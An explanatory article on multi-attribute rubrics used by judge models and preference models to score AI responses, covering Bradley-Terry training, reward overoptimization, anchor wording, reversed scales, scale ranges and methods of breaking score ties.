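# Multi-attribute rubrics for judging AI responses and building preference models

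## What a preference model is and why its judgement is split into attributes

A multi-attribute rubric is a list of attributes on which a person or a language model scores a response, such as factual correctness, readability and relevance to the question. Developers of AI assistants use these rubrics to evaluate responses and to build preference models. A preference model (also called a reward model) predicts which of two responses people will prefer, usually by giving each response a number. Developers use these numbers to pick the best of several responses or to train an assistant to produce better ones. Most preference models are trained on one overall verdict per pair of responses. A rubric replaces or supplements that verdict with several narrower ones.

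An example from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) shows why this might matter. The paper tested preference models from the AI company Anthropic on two responses to a question about how the US presidential election works. One response apologises for not knowing and suggests Google. The other explains the Electoral College over several sentences and cites a government website, but it says there are 270 electors and that 250 are needed to win, when there are 538 and a majority is 270. Anyone choosing between the two must weigh accuracy against detail, and the dataset keeps only the choice. The people who built this test pair marked the honest response as better, but the preference models strongly favoured the other one. Bai and colleagues found that the models made two more confident errors of this sort.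 They suspected that the models did badly partly because people had written the misleading response, whereas the training data held only machine-written ones.

A preference label records which response was preferred, but not why. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example in which someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". OpenAI's GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change and recommends checking a recent source. GPT-4's response is preferred and correct, but it is also longer, more cautious and more polite, and the label is consistent with any of these reasons. A dataset can separate correctness from length if enough of its pairs set a short correct response against a long wrong one. Otherwise, a preference model trained on it may learn to favour length. Wang, Dong and colleagues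 (2023), in *HelpSteer*, rated attributes separately because existing preference datasets do not specify what makes one response more helpful than another, so models trained on them can learn to favour long responses simply for being long.

Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response is only better than the alternative, and that both may be wrong. The strength of the preference is usually lost too. Bai and colleagues let people mark how strongly they preferred a response, but dropped the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally.

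### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry formula

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. Research on attributes repeatedly uses two public collections of such pairs.

To collect the HH-RLHF dataset, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) chat with an assistant. At each turn, the workers saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The dataset has about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmfulness comparisons.

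The *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)* contains 385,000 pairs of human-written replies to questions in 18 Reddit forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. According to its Hugging Face page, the creators inferred preferences from votes instead of having people label the pairs. They counted a comment as preferred if it was posted later than the other but had a higher score, because more time to collect votes could not explain its lead.

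Neither dataset records which response was true. The Anthropic researchers did not expect crowdworkers to check many facts, and found that the crowdworkers often preferred responses containing dead web links. The researchers' own choices matched the crowdworkers' only about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The SHP creators warn that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one, and that Reddit users see the current score when they vote, which draws further votes to comments that already lead. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still uses data from four of SHP's forums.

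To fit a preference model to such pairs, researchers need a rule that links scores to choices. The usual rule comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each item has a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If each strength is written as e^R, where the score R can be any number, the rule becomes:

p(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(R(A) − R(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

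Suppose the model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 people in 100 would choose A. A difference of 0 gives 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives 95. The training penalty for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. Since the formula uses only the difference, adding 10 to every score would change nothing, and a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

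In practice R is a language model whose final layer, which would normally predict the next word, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. The new layer computes a weighted sum of the network's internal features (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model). Training normally adjusts these weights together with the rest of the network. Bai and colleagues found that for models trained only on helpfulness data, the predicted rates of preference closely matched the observed ones, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident. Errors are more likely on harder or noisier data. The SHP project's 3-billion-parameter model, trained on Reddit pairs and Anthropic's helpfulness data, picks the preferred response 72.8 percent of the time.

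### Selection, training and overoptimization

The simplest use of the score is best-of-n selection, in which the assistant generates n responses to the same prompt, the preference model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. This method doesn't change the assistant, but it uses computation on responses that are discarded.

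Reinforcement learning uses the same score to change the assistant. The assistant generates responses, the preference model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the assistant's responses drift from those of the original model. They measure this drift by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to every response. Best-of-n selection also has a KL divergence from the original model, equal to ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 responses and about 10 for 60,000.

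Both uses optimize against a model that only approximates what people want. Overoptimization means pushing the preference model's score up until real quality stops improving or gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" preference model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller preference models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs labelled by the gold model, and then optimized responses against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

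For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants that depend on the preference model. The gold score therefore peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger preference models and more data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the models barely beat chance. The KL penalty, though widely used, acted like stopping the training early in this set-up and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues thought the result might depend on their training settings.

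*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the term overoptimization only for the stage at which a rising score lowers true quality. It shows that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the permitted KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons fit this law closely. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit that the data sets on the gain by about 40 percent. This is a reason to look for improvements in the form of the preference model as well as in the amount of data.

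### Judge models and two ways of splitting the score

One alternative is to use a judge model, which is an existing language model prompted to score or compare responses. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) lists both choosing between two responses and giving one response a number as common practices. A number that rates overall quality, without separate scores for separate attributes, is a holistic score. The prompt may still mention attributes. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), for example, the prompt tells the judge model to consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness and then return a single integer from 0 to 100. Like a human's choice between responses, this integer doesn't show how the judge traded accuracy against clarity.

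Preference models that keep the attributes separate follow two main designs. In the first, a prompted judge model scores the response on each attribute, and a weighted sum combines the scores, with weights fitted to human preference pairs. *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) describes this design. In the second, people rate many responses on each attribute, and developers train a network to reproduce those ratings. HelpSteer, a dataset for this purpose, has about 37,000 responses rated for correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness. Networks trained this way are in regular use alongside those that give a single score. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the insides of reward models, lists NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which has several outputs, among production models.

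### Reasons for splitting the judgement

Go and colleagues give three reasons to expect a split judgement to work better. All three are hypotheses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The most intuitive reason for splitting the judgement is that people can inspect the result. When a holistic score is low, a developer has to guess why, and attribute scores narrow the possibilities. Go and colleagues show two responses to a request for some history of the Mona Lisa. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored them, and the scores are expressed in standard deviations above or below the average response. One response correctly describes a famous painting in the Louvre attributed to Leonardo da Vinci. The other credits the picture to a "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" in the late 18th century. Both score 1.90 for having enough detail, but on factuality the correct response scores 1.69 and the invented one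 0.28. The single label on the election pair lacked this distinction. However, the factuality score is informative only if it responds to facts, and a judge model might instead give high factuality scores to anything fluent. Go and colleagues found that scores on most of their attributes rose and fell together, which could mean that good responses tend to be good in several ways, or that the judge model was partly giving the same score under different names.

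They also expect narrower questions to be easier to answer. A language model may answer "Is this text easy to read?" more reliably than "Is this text preferable?" *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) similarly argues that scoring by criteria makes the judge model consider each quality in turn, whereas a holistic judgement combines them in one step. Psychologists have long documented a halo effect in human ratings, in which an overall impression influences the scores on separate qualities. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites this effect as a reason to ask a judge model about one criterion at a time.

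In a small test, Go and colleagues used Flan-T5, an open language model from Google, to score 16 candidate responses per prompt. They kept the best and had Anthropic's Claude 2 compare it with a candidate picked at random. The selected response won 70.7 percent of the time when Flan-T5 was asked a single holistic question about helpfulness, 74.2 percent with 14 features (13 attributes and the length of the response), and 75.4 percent with the six most important features. The standard errors are between 3 and 4 percentage points, so the differences among these three results could easily be noise. Responses selected by an ordinary preference model, fine-tuned from the same Flan-T5, won 58.8 percent of the time. Most of the improvement over the ordinary model came from prompting a general-purpose language model with one broad question, and splitting the question added little that this test could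 detect. Go and colleagues suspect that they had too little preference data to train the ordinary model well.

The statistical argument for splitting is that a model with fewer fitted parameters is less likely to learn accidental patterns in its data. An ordinary preference model built on Flan-T5 has 3 billion adjustable parameters, enough to pick up any quirk that happens to go with the preferred responses in a particular sample. A compositional model built on Flan-T5 leaves the language model unchanged and fits only 14 weights. If the argument is right, two compositional models trained on separate halves of a dataset should agree with each other more than two ordinary models do, and should stay reliable at larger values of n in best-of-n selection. The argument does not apply to networks trained on attribute ratings, which have as many adjustable parameters as any other network of their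 size. If those networks are less likely to learn such quirks, the reason must be the extra information in the ratings.

Using only a few weights also has drawbacks. The weights are fitted to scores from a judge model with billions of parameters, and if that model systematically overrates long responses, the scores contain that error before any weights are fitted. A short list of attributes limits what the preference model can learn. If people like a joke in a response and no attribute covers humour, the combined score can reflect this only as far as a broad attribute such as helpfulness captures it.

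## How an attribute is written: the description and the two ends of the scale

In a compositional preference model, the wording of the prompt is the judge model's only guide to what an attribute means. Go and colleagues used one prompt template for all 13 of their attributes, with blanks for a description of the attribute, a phrase for the lowest score and a phrase for the highest.

The template opens with a statement that the judge model will see a conversation between a human and an AI assistant. The judge rates how well the reply fits the description on a scale from 1 to 10. The two anchor phrases define 1 and 10, but the template doesn't define the numbers in between. The conversation comes next, followed by an instruction to output only a number. For the Reddit pairs in SHP, the opening refers to a post and a reply instead of a conversation.

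In one of the paper's examples, someone asks why Lucifer is called the "morning star", and the reply is that Lucifer is the brightest star in the sky. This is partly right, since the morning star is bright, but it is a planet, Venus. When the blanks are filled in for factuality, the judge rates whether the reply "is factually correct" on a scale from 1 ("egregiously incorrect") to 10 ("fully correct"). GPT-3.5 scored this reply 0.84 standard deviations above the average response.

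Go and colleagues print only standardised scores like this one, but the original scores can be recovered. The factuality scores in their examples differ by multiples of about 0.28 standard deviations, and the highest and lowest are nine of these steps apart. On a 1 to 10 scale, these two must be a 10 and a 1. The Lucifer reply therefore scored 7, and the average response about 4. The correct reply about the Mona Lisa scored 10, and the invented one scored 5 despite getting both the painter and the century wrong. It is hard to say whether 5 is too generous, because the prompt doesn't define a 5.

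### The thirteen attributes

| Attribute | Description: the reply... | 1 means | 10 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | is helpful for the original poster | not helpful | very helpful |
| Factuality | is factually correct | egregiously incorrect | fully correct |
| Readability | is easy to read and not too technical for the original poster | very difficult to read | very easy to read |
| Relevance | is relevant to the original poster's question | off-topic | very relevant |
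| Biased | is biased or one-sided | very biased | not biased at all |
| Specificity | is specific enough | too vague | very specific |
| Intent | understands the original poster's intent | failure of understanding | perfect understanding |
| Easy to understand | is easy to understand | very difficult to understand | very easy to understand |
| Enough detail | provides enough detail to be helpful | too little detail | very detailed |
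| Fails to consider individual preferences | fails to consider the original poster's cultural or individual preferences | fails to consider the original poster's preferences | takes into account the original poster's preferences |
| Repetitive | is repetitive | very repetitive | not repetitive |
| Fails to consider context | fails to consider the original poster's context | fails to consider the original poster's context | takes into account the original poster's context |
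| Too long | is too long | too long | not too long |

The helpfulness anchors only add "not" or "very" to the description, so they leave the judge model to determine what counts as helpful. The factuality anchors are more informative. The lowest score is for "egregiously incorrect" replies, which implies that a reply with an ordinary mistake should score above 1. Neither the description nor the anchors cover a reply that makes no factual claims, such as a joke. The low anchor for relevance, "off-topic", names a recognisable failure, so it is clearer than "not relevant" would be.

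Some anchors don't match their descriptions. A reply has "enough detail" once it has as much as the reader needs, but the top of that scale is "very detailed", so a reply with far too much detail could earn a 10. Specificity has the same problem. On the length item, a one-word reply is certainly "not too long" and could also earn a 10. The descriptions also mention an "original poster", a term from online forums, even when the judge is scoring a conversation with an AI assistant.

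### Double-barrelled and overlapping attributes

The readability item is what survey researchers call a double-barrelled question, one that asks about two things but allows only one answer. A reply about blood pressure might use short, clear sentences but leave several medical abbreviations unexplained, which makes it easy to read but too technical for many people. The judge model could average the two, score the worse one or ignore one of them, and a reader couldn't tell which from the score. Both anchors concern only reading difficulty, so a judge that relied on them would ignore the technical language.

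Readability also overlaps with "easy to understand", although Go and colleagues wanted attributes that cover preference broadly without too much overlap. It is hard to think of a reply that is very easy to read but very hard to understand. When two attributes measure nearly the same thing, fitting can split the weight between them almost arbitrarily.

The usual remedy for a double-barrelled item is to split it. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) describes a rubric in which criteria joined by "and" are split into separate items, so that a pass or fail has one meaning. *PReMISE* (2026), a paper on auditing rubrics, gives an example of what can go wrong when items are not split. A judge scores a customer-service answer on whether it is "helpful, factual, and clear". The answer is fluent but invents a 60-day return window, when the policy allows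 30 days for electronics. The judge may still give it a high score because it has two of the three qualities.

### Descriptions that contradict their scales

The bias item has a more serious flaw. The judge has to decide whether a reply "is biased or one-sided", which suggests that a high number means a lot of bias, but 10 means "not biased at all". The items on repetition and excessive length, and the two that begin with "fails to consider", have the same reversal. Go and colleagues give biasedness as an example of a quality that should go with less preferred replies, which fits the item's description but not its scale.

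The fitted weights for the bias item are positive for both GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5, meaning that replies with higher scores tended to be preferred, other attributes being equal. If people dislike bias, this suggests that the judges mostly followed the anchors. But a judge could also have ignored both the description and the anchors and given high numbers to any reply that seemed good. The weights for the item on individual preferences are slightly negative for both judges, which fits neither explanation well, although weights this small are easily affected by overlap with other attributes.

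A reversed item does little damage to the predictions if the judge always misreads it in the same way, because fitting would give it a negative weight, though its label would still mislead anyone who inspected the model. The predictions suffer more when a judge follows the anchors for some replies and the description for others, since no single weight can correct for that.

Different judges can also read the same item in opposite directions. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), a Claude judge gave 222 conversations a score of 8 or more on an item about the severity of contradictions, and GPT-5.4 scored 218 of these below 3. The paper attributes this to the prompt, which did not make clear whether 10 meant many contradictions or none. The planned fix is to add explicit anchor sentences. The ranking of the tested models was almost identical with and without the item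 (a rank correlation of 0.998), so the problem was not visible in the total score.

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) directly tests whether judges follow the anchors or the numbers, using seven judge models and five benchmarks. It swaps the ends of the scale so that 1 is the best score instead of 5. A judge that follows the anchors should change a 4 to a 2, which becomes a 4 again after conversion, while a judge that follows the numbers will answer 4 both times. The comparison also has to allow for the possibility that a judge may give the same reply different scores even when the scale is unchanged.

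The paper also proposes scoring in both directions and averaging the results. On a 1 to 10 scale, a reversed score s converts to 11 − s. If a judge gives a reply 8 in both directions, the average is (8 + 3)/2 = 5.5. Any other repeated number also averages to 5.5, so a judge that ignores the anchors contributes no information rather than misleading information. This requires a second prompt for every attribute.

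There is evidence that small judges sometimes ignore the meaning of a criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model mark replies to medical questions as passing or failing a criterion. They then reversed the criterion and left the reply unchanged, which should have reversed every verdict. Only 16.8 percent of verdicts changed for replies by Gemma, and 32.2 percent for replies by LLaMA. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria, and although the researchers checked them by hand, some may not have been exact opposites. The judge is also far weaker than current models.

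### The paraphrase test

To test whether their results depended on the exact wording, Go and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rephrase the descriptions and anchors, then repeated the best-of-16 test with Flan-T5 as the judge model. With the reworded attributes, the selected response beat a random one 71.7 percent of the time (standard error 2.3 points), compared with 74.2 percent (3.4 points) for the originals. They concluded that the model is somewhat robust to the choice of prompt.

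The 2.5-point difference has a standard error of about 4 points if the two results are independent, so the test can't rule out a loss of 10 points or a gain of 5. The test also changed all 13 attributes at once, so improvements in some may have made damage to others harder to see.

Several of the changes went beyond style. The description of the bias item became "presents an objective and impartial perspective", which agrees with a scale running up to "completely unbiased". The descriptions of the repetition and length items also stopped running opposite to their scales, but those of the two "fails to consider" items did not. Readability became a single question about whether the style suits the poster's level of understanding. Its anchors still run from "extremely difficult to read" to "exceptionally easy to read", though a style that suits an expert may be difficult for everyone else. Some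 rewordings added new problems. For example, factuality now required information to be "accurate and verifiable", but a true statement isn't always easy to verify. The test compared two imperfect sets of attributes, so the similar win rates do not show that fixing a flawed item has no effect.

### Other formats: described levels, neutral scales and yes/no questions

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used a more detailed format for people who rated responses for NVIDIA. Each of its five scales runs from 0 to 4, and the instructions describe every level. For helpfulness, a 2 means the response is partially helpful but misses the user's overall goal in some way, and a 3 means it is mostly helpful with room for improvement. Raters also saw example responses with their scores. The descriptions and examples give raters a shared understanding of the middle scores, while in Go and colleagues'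 format the judge has to decide what those scores mean.

Longer descriptions leave more room for double-barrelled wording, which covers two qualities at once. For example, HelpSteer2's correctness scale also covers completeness. A 3 allows a small amount of missing information but nothing misleading, and a 2 describes a mixture of correct and incorrect information. A response that is entirely accurate but leaves out half of what the user asked for fits neither level.

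Described levels did not guarantee agreement between raters either. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. In the final dataset it was 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness, but only 0.43 for coherence and complexity. Most responses were close to the top of the coherence scale, which leaves little variation to agree about. Agreement on helpfulness was initially 0.47. It rose after Wang and colleagues gave clearer guidance on difficult cases, added raters and removed about half of all annotations, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the level descriptions.

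On two of HelpSteer2's scales, complexity and verbosity, a higher score is not meant to be better. Complexity runs from language a child could follow to expert language. Verbosity runs from the shortest possible answer to a very long one, relative to what the prompt calls for. In one example, the question is whether a paragraph contains any religious comments. The answer "No" gets 0 for verbosity and 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence with the same meaning gets 2 for verbosity and 3 for helpfulness.

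With a neutral scale, the rater doesn't have to decide what length is best, and developers can learn this from preference data. However, a single weight in a weighted sum can only favour longer responses or shorter ones. If people prefer a moderate length, the model needs an extra term, such as the distance from a target length. Go and colleagues' "too long" item avoids this problem because the judge decides what counts as too long, but the result then depends on the judge's taste.

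HelpSteer2 also has yes/no questions about particular faults. Under correctness, raters could tick boxes for incorrect information, irrelevant information, missing key information and a false premise. Under coherence, there were boxes for repetition, changes of style and contradictions. The correctness boxes separate an accurate but incomplete response from a complete but inaccurate one, which the correctness scale does not. None of the boxes record severity, so a response with one wrong date gets the same tick as a response with an invented biography.

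A scale records severity only if the judge uses its full range. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents a framework for rubric-based scoring, reports that judge models tend to give scores at the extremes of graded scales, and that using fewer levels partly reduces the problem. It also notes that some qualities are hard to turn into yes/no questions. For factuality, it may make sense to use both a tick box for whether there is an error and a short scale for how much the error matters.

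### The choice of numbers

Go and colleagues' 1 to 10 scale may not be the best choice. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students and six judge models scored the same 150 items on each scale, 25 from each of six benchmarks covering tasks such as summarisation, toxicity and truthfulness. All raters could use decimals. The students used each scale in a separate session, about a week or more apart.

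The study measured agreement between the average human score and the average model score with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of scores are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one group consistently gives higher scores than the other. The intraclass correlation was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.840 on the 0 to 100 scale and 0.805 on the 0 to 10 scale. The average gap between human and model scores on those scales, in the same order, was 11.1, 11.5 and 12.2 percent of the range.

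The 0 to 5 scale did best on four of the six benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a set of general questions to an assistant, the 0 to 10 scale did best, with an agreement of 0.570 against 0.517 for 0 to 5. MT-Bench is the closest of the six to the replies that Go and colleagues scored, but it had only 25 items, so this difference could be chance. Most of the prompts also had no anchor phrases, so the study does not show whether good anchors would remove the difference.

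*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found a slight advantage for finer scales. Ten models rated the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each. After conversion to a 7-point scale, the average error was 0.44 points for the 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 scales, and 0.55 for the 1 to 7 and −3 to 3 scales. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Li and colleagues' result. The 1 to 7 and −3 to 3 scales allowed only whole numbers, while the human score for each sentence was an average of 10 or 15 ratings and usually a fraction. A finer scale can match a fraction more closely, but this advantage disappears when every scale allows decimals.

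Numbers also have their own associations. On the −3 to 3 scale, the models overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think this is because zero suggests "neutral", when on this scale it means halfway to the most toxic sentence. The error shrank when the prompt defined each score more clearly.

Changing the range of a scale can move individual scores considerably. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt, response and criteria fixed and tried 13 ranges with GPT-5-mini as the judge. After conversion to a 100-point scale, 14.2 percent of scores differed by more than 10 points from the score on a 0 to 5 scale. On a test of instruction following, switching to a 0 to 100 scale moved 24.2 percent of scores by more than 10 points. Rounding to whole numbers on the 0 to 5 scale can shift a score by at most 10 points, so it cannot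 fully explain these differences. Variation between runs may explain some of the rest, since the range from 0.74 to 1.48 moved 28.8 percent of scores on one benchmark in one comparison and 13.8 percent in another.

### Tests of anchor wording

The closest test of Go and colleagues' format is *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025), which examined how many score levels need a description. It used tasks with handwritten criteria and a description for each score from 1 to 5. Deleting the descriptions of 2, 3 and 4 made little difference to how well the scores of GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model matched human ratings. Removing the criteria altogether lowered the correlation with human ratings from 0.666 to 0.591 for GPT-4o and from 0.641 to 0.555 for LLaMA.

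This supports describing only the two ends of the scale, but the prompts also contained a reference answer that deserved a 5, so the judges had an example of the top score as well as a description. Go and colleagues' judges had only a phrase of a few words.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results suggest that fuller descriptions help with some attributes. Their short toxicity prompt described only the two ends of the scale and included three examples, while a longer version described every value. With the longer version, agreement with human ratings rose from 0.916 to 0.941, where 1 is perfect. For sentiment, it stayed at about 0.96 whichever prompt they used. People agreed with each other less about toxicity than about sentiment, so the extra guidance may matter more for attributes whose meaning is less settled. But the longer prompt also had more examples and a step-by-step procedure, and any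 of these differences could have produced the gain.

Other studies reword larger parts of the prompt. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) compares an original rubric with a reordered version and a paraphrased one. Scores tended to shift more with methods that rely directly on the rubric text than with methods that adjust the scores afterwards, and the gap was smaller for short, simple rubrics. *JudgeSense* (2026) presents 880 items under two wordings of the same instruction. It cautions that judges also change their verdicts when an identical prompt is repeated, so a raw count of changed verdicts overstates the effect of wording.

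Stable scores can still be wrong. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric made judge models agree more with one another but not with people. If two judge models agree more after a developer rewrites an anchor, the new wording is clearer to them, but they may still be scoring something other than what people mean by the attribute.

None of these experiments changes only the wording of the anchor phrases. Yamauchi and colleagues removed descriptions, *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* reversed the numbers, and the paraphrase studies changed the description or instruction along with the anchors. Whether "egregiously incorrect" works better than "incorrect" at the bottom of a factuality scale remains untested.

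### Rewriting the bias item

The bias item needs more than a reversed description. "Biased or one-sided" is double-barrelled, because a reply can be one-sided without being biased. An explanation of why the Earth is round has no duty to argue for a flat one. A better version might read:

- **Description:** fairly represents the main views that informed people hold on the question
- **1 means:** presents one disputed view as if it were settled
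- **10 means:** represents all the main informed views fairly

The description and the scale now point in the same direction, and the bottom anchor describes something a judge can look for in the text. The prompt would also need a rule for questions on which informed people agree, such as the boiling point of water. The rule could be to give every reply to such a question a 10, because equal scores cancel out when the preference model compares two replies.

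The new wording is narrower than "biased", which also covers insulting stereotypes. A reply could represent every view fairly and still contain such a stereotype. A developer who cares about both should add a second attribute for stereotypes instead of joining the two with "or".

The rewrite is untested, but a small trial would take little work. A developer could take balanced replies to disputed questions, delete the opposing view from each and check that the score falls. Scoring the same replies again with the anchors for 1 and 10 swapped would show whether the judge was following them. The scores would still need to be compared with human ratings, since people may differ from the judge on which views count as informed.

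## How a judge model scores each attribute, and whether the scores are distinct

Go and colleagues send the judge model a separate request for each attribute. The requests share no context, so the judge scores readability without access to its factuality score.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picking one. Most chat systems pick partly at random. Go and colleagues always took the most likely token instead, so a response should get the same score every time.

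Scoring n responses on C attributes takes C × n requests. Choosing the best of 16 responses takes 16 requests with a holistic score and 208 with Go and colleagues' 13 attributes. Fitting the weights on 20,000 preference pairs means scoring 40,000 responses, which takes 520,000 requests with those attributes. Go and colleagues tested selection from up to 256 responses per prompt with Flan-T5 as the judge, but stopped at 16 with GPT-3.5 because of the computing cost. The requests can run at the same time, so the user doesn't have to wait 13 times as long, but the developer still pays for all of them.

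### The most likely number and the average

A scale from 1 to 10 allows only ten scores, so ties are common. In one of Go and colleagues' examples, someone asks what they can create with the programming language Java. One reply is a full sentence about applications that run on a computer, and the other is the single word "Robots". Both get the same readability score. That tie may be fair, since both replies are easy to read, but a tie can also hide a difference that the judge detected.

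Suppose a judge gives two responses these probabilities for each readability score:

| Score | Probability for response A | Probability for response B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The most likely score is 8 for both, so they tie. The alternative is to multiply each score by its probability and add up the results:

- **Response A:** 7 × 0.25 + 8 × 0.60 + 9 × 0.15 = 7.90
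- **Response B:** 7 × 0.05 + 8 × 0.55 + 9 × 0.40 = 8.35

The average puts B ahead by 0.45 points because the judge gave a 9 a much higher probability for B than for A. Averaging needs no extra requests, since the model computes these probabilities anyway, but the developer must be able to see them, and some commercial services don't allow that. A scale that goes up to 10 can also cause a problem, because some models write 10 as two tokens, "1" and "0". The probability of "1" as the first token then combines the probabilities of the worst score and the best.

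### Unstable, bunched and tied scores

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured how much is lost when a judge prints only a whole number. It used 5,000 prompts from the Tülu Preference Mixture, a public collection that pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. Twelve judge models each gave every response an overall score ten times, with the usual randomness turned on.

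With the two most consistent judges, 70 to 80 percent of the scores matched the most frequent score for the same response, compared with only 40 to 50 percent for some of the others. Always taking the most likely token, as Go and colleagues did, removes this variation from the output but doesn't change the underlying probabilities. If a judge would give an 8 in 55 percent of runs and a 9 in the rest, the fixed score of 8 hides that a 9 was almost as likely.

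The scores also bunched near the top of the 1 to 10 scale. Two of the largest judges gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most responses look good when a judge has no other response or reference answer to compare them with.

The share of ties is the gap between two measures of how often the judges' scores agreed with GPT-4's preferences. The strict measure counted a pair as agreement only if the preferred response scored higher, while the lenient measure also counted ties. On a 1 to 5 scale, the share of ties ranged from 42.5 percent of pairs for one 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 69.0 percent for InternLM2.5, a 20-billion-parameter model. On a 1 to 10 scale, it ranged from 22.9 to 47.7 percent.

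The finer scale produced fewer ties for all 12 judges, but it did not always help them choose the better response. When InternLM2.5 moved from five levels to ten, the share of pairs it ordered correctly rose by 17.4 points and the share it ordered wrongly rose by 17.8, about what breaking the ties at random would produce. For the large Llama model, correct orderings rose by 11.1 points and wrong ones by 4.3, so the extra levels did help it choose correctly.

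### Three ways to get a finer score

Girrbach and colleagues tested three alternatives to the printed number. The first is the probability-weighted average described above. The second is the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether the response is good. The third is the output of a probe, a small model trained to predict quality from the judge's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it reads the text). The table gives the average accuracy on ten sets of preference pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. The researchers broke ties between printed scores at random.

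| Judge model | Printed score, 1 to 10 | Weighted average | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 79–80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

The weighted average helped three judges by 4 to 6 points and made Qwen3 14B much worse. Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging, didn't follow the instruction to answer with only a number or a "yes", so neither of the first two methods worked with it. The probes worked with all three judges they were tried on, but they need training data, and avoiding that is one reason to prompt an existing model.

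Another test was closer to best-of-n selection. Girrbach and colleagues collected responses from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts and compared each judge's ranking of the responses with GPT-5-mini's. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Replacing the printed score with the weighted average raised the correlation from 0.30 to 0.45 for Llama, from 0.40 to 0.48 for Selene, and from 0.38 to 0.42 for Phi-4. For Qwen3 it fell from 0.40 to −0.15, so the ranking tended slightly toward the reverse of GPT-5-mini's.

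The average had much less effect on agreement with ratings of single responses. Across seven sets of ratings by people or GPT-4, the correlation for Llama, Phi-4 and Selene changed by no more than 0.01. This makes sense if the average mainly helps by separating responses that would otherwise tie. It makes the judge's score more precise but doesn't correct a score that is wrong.

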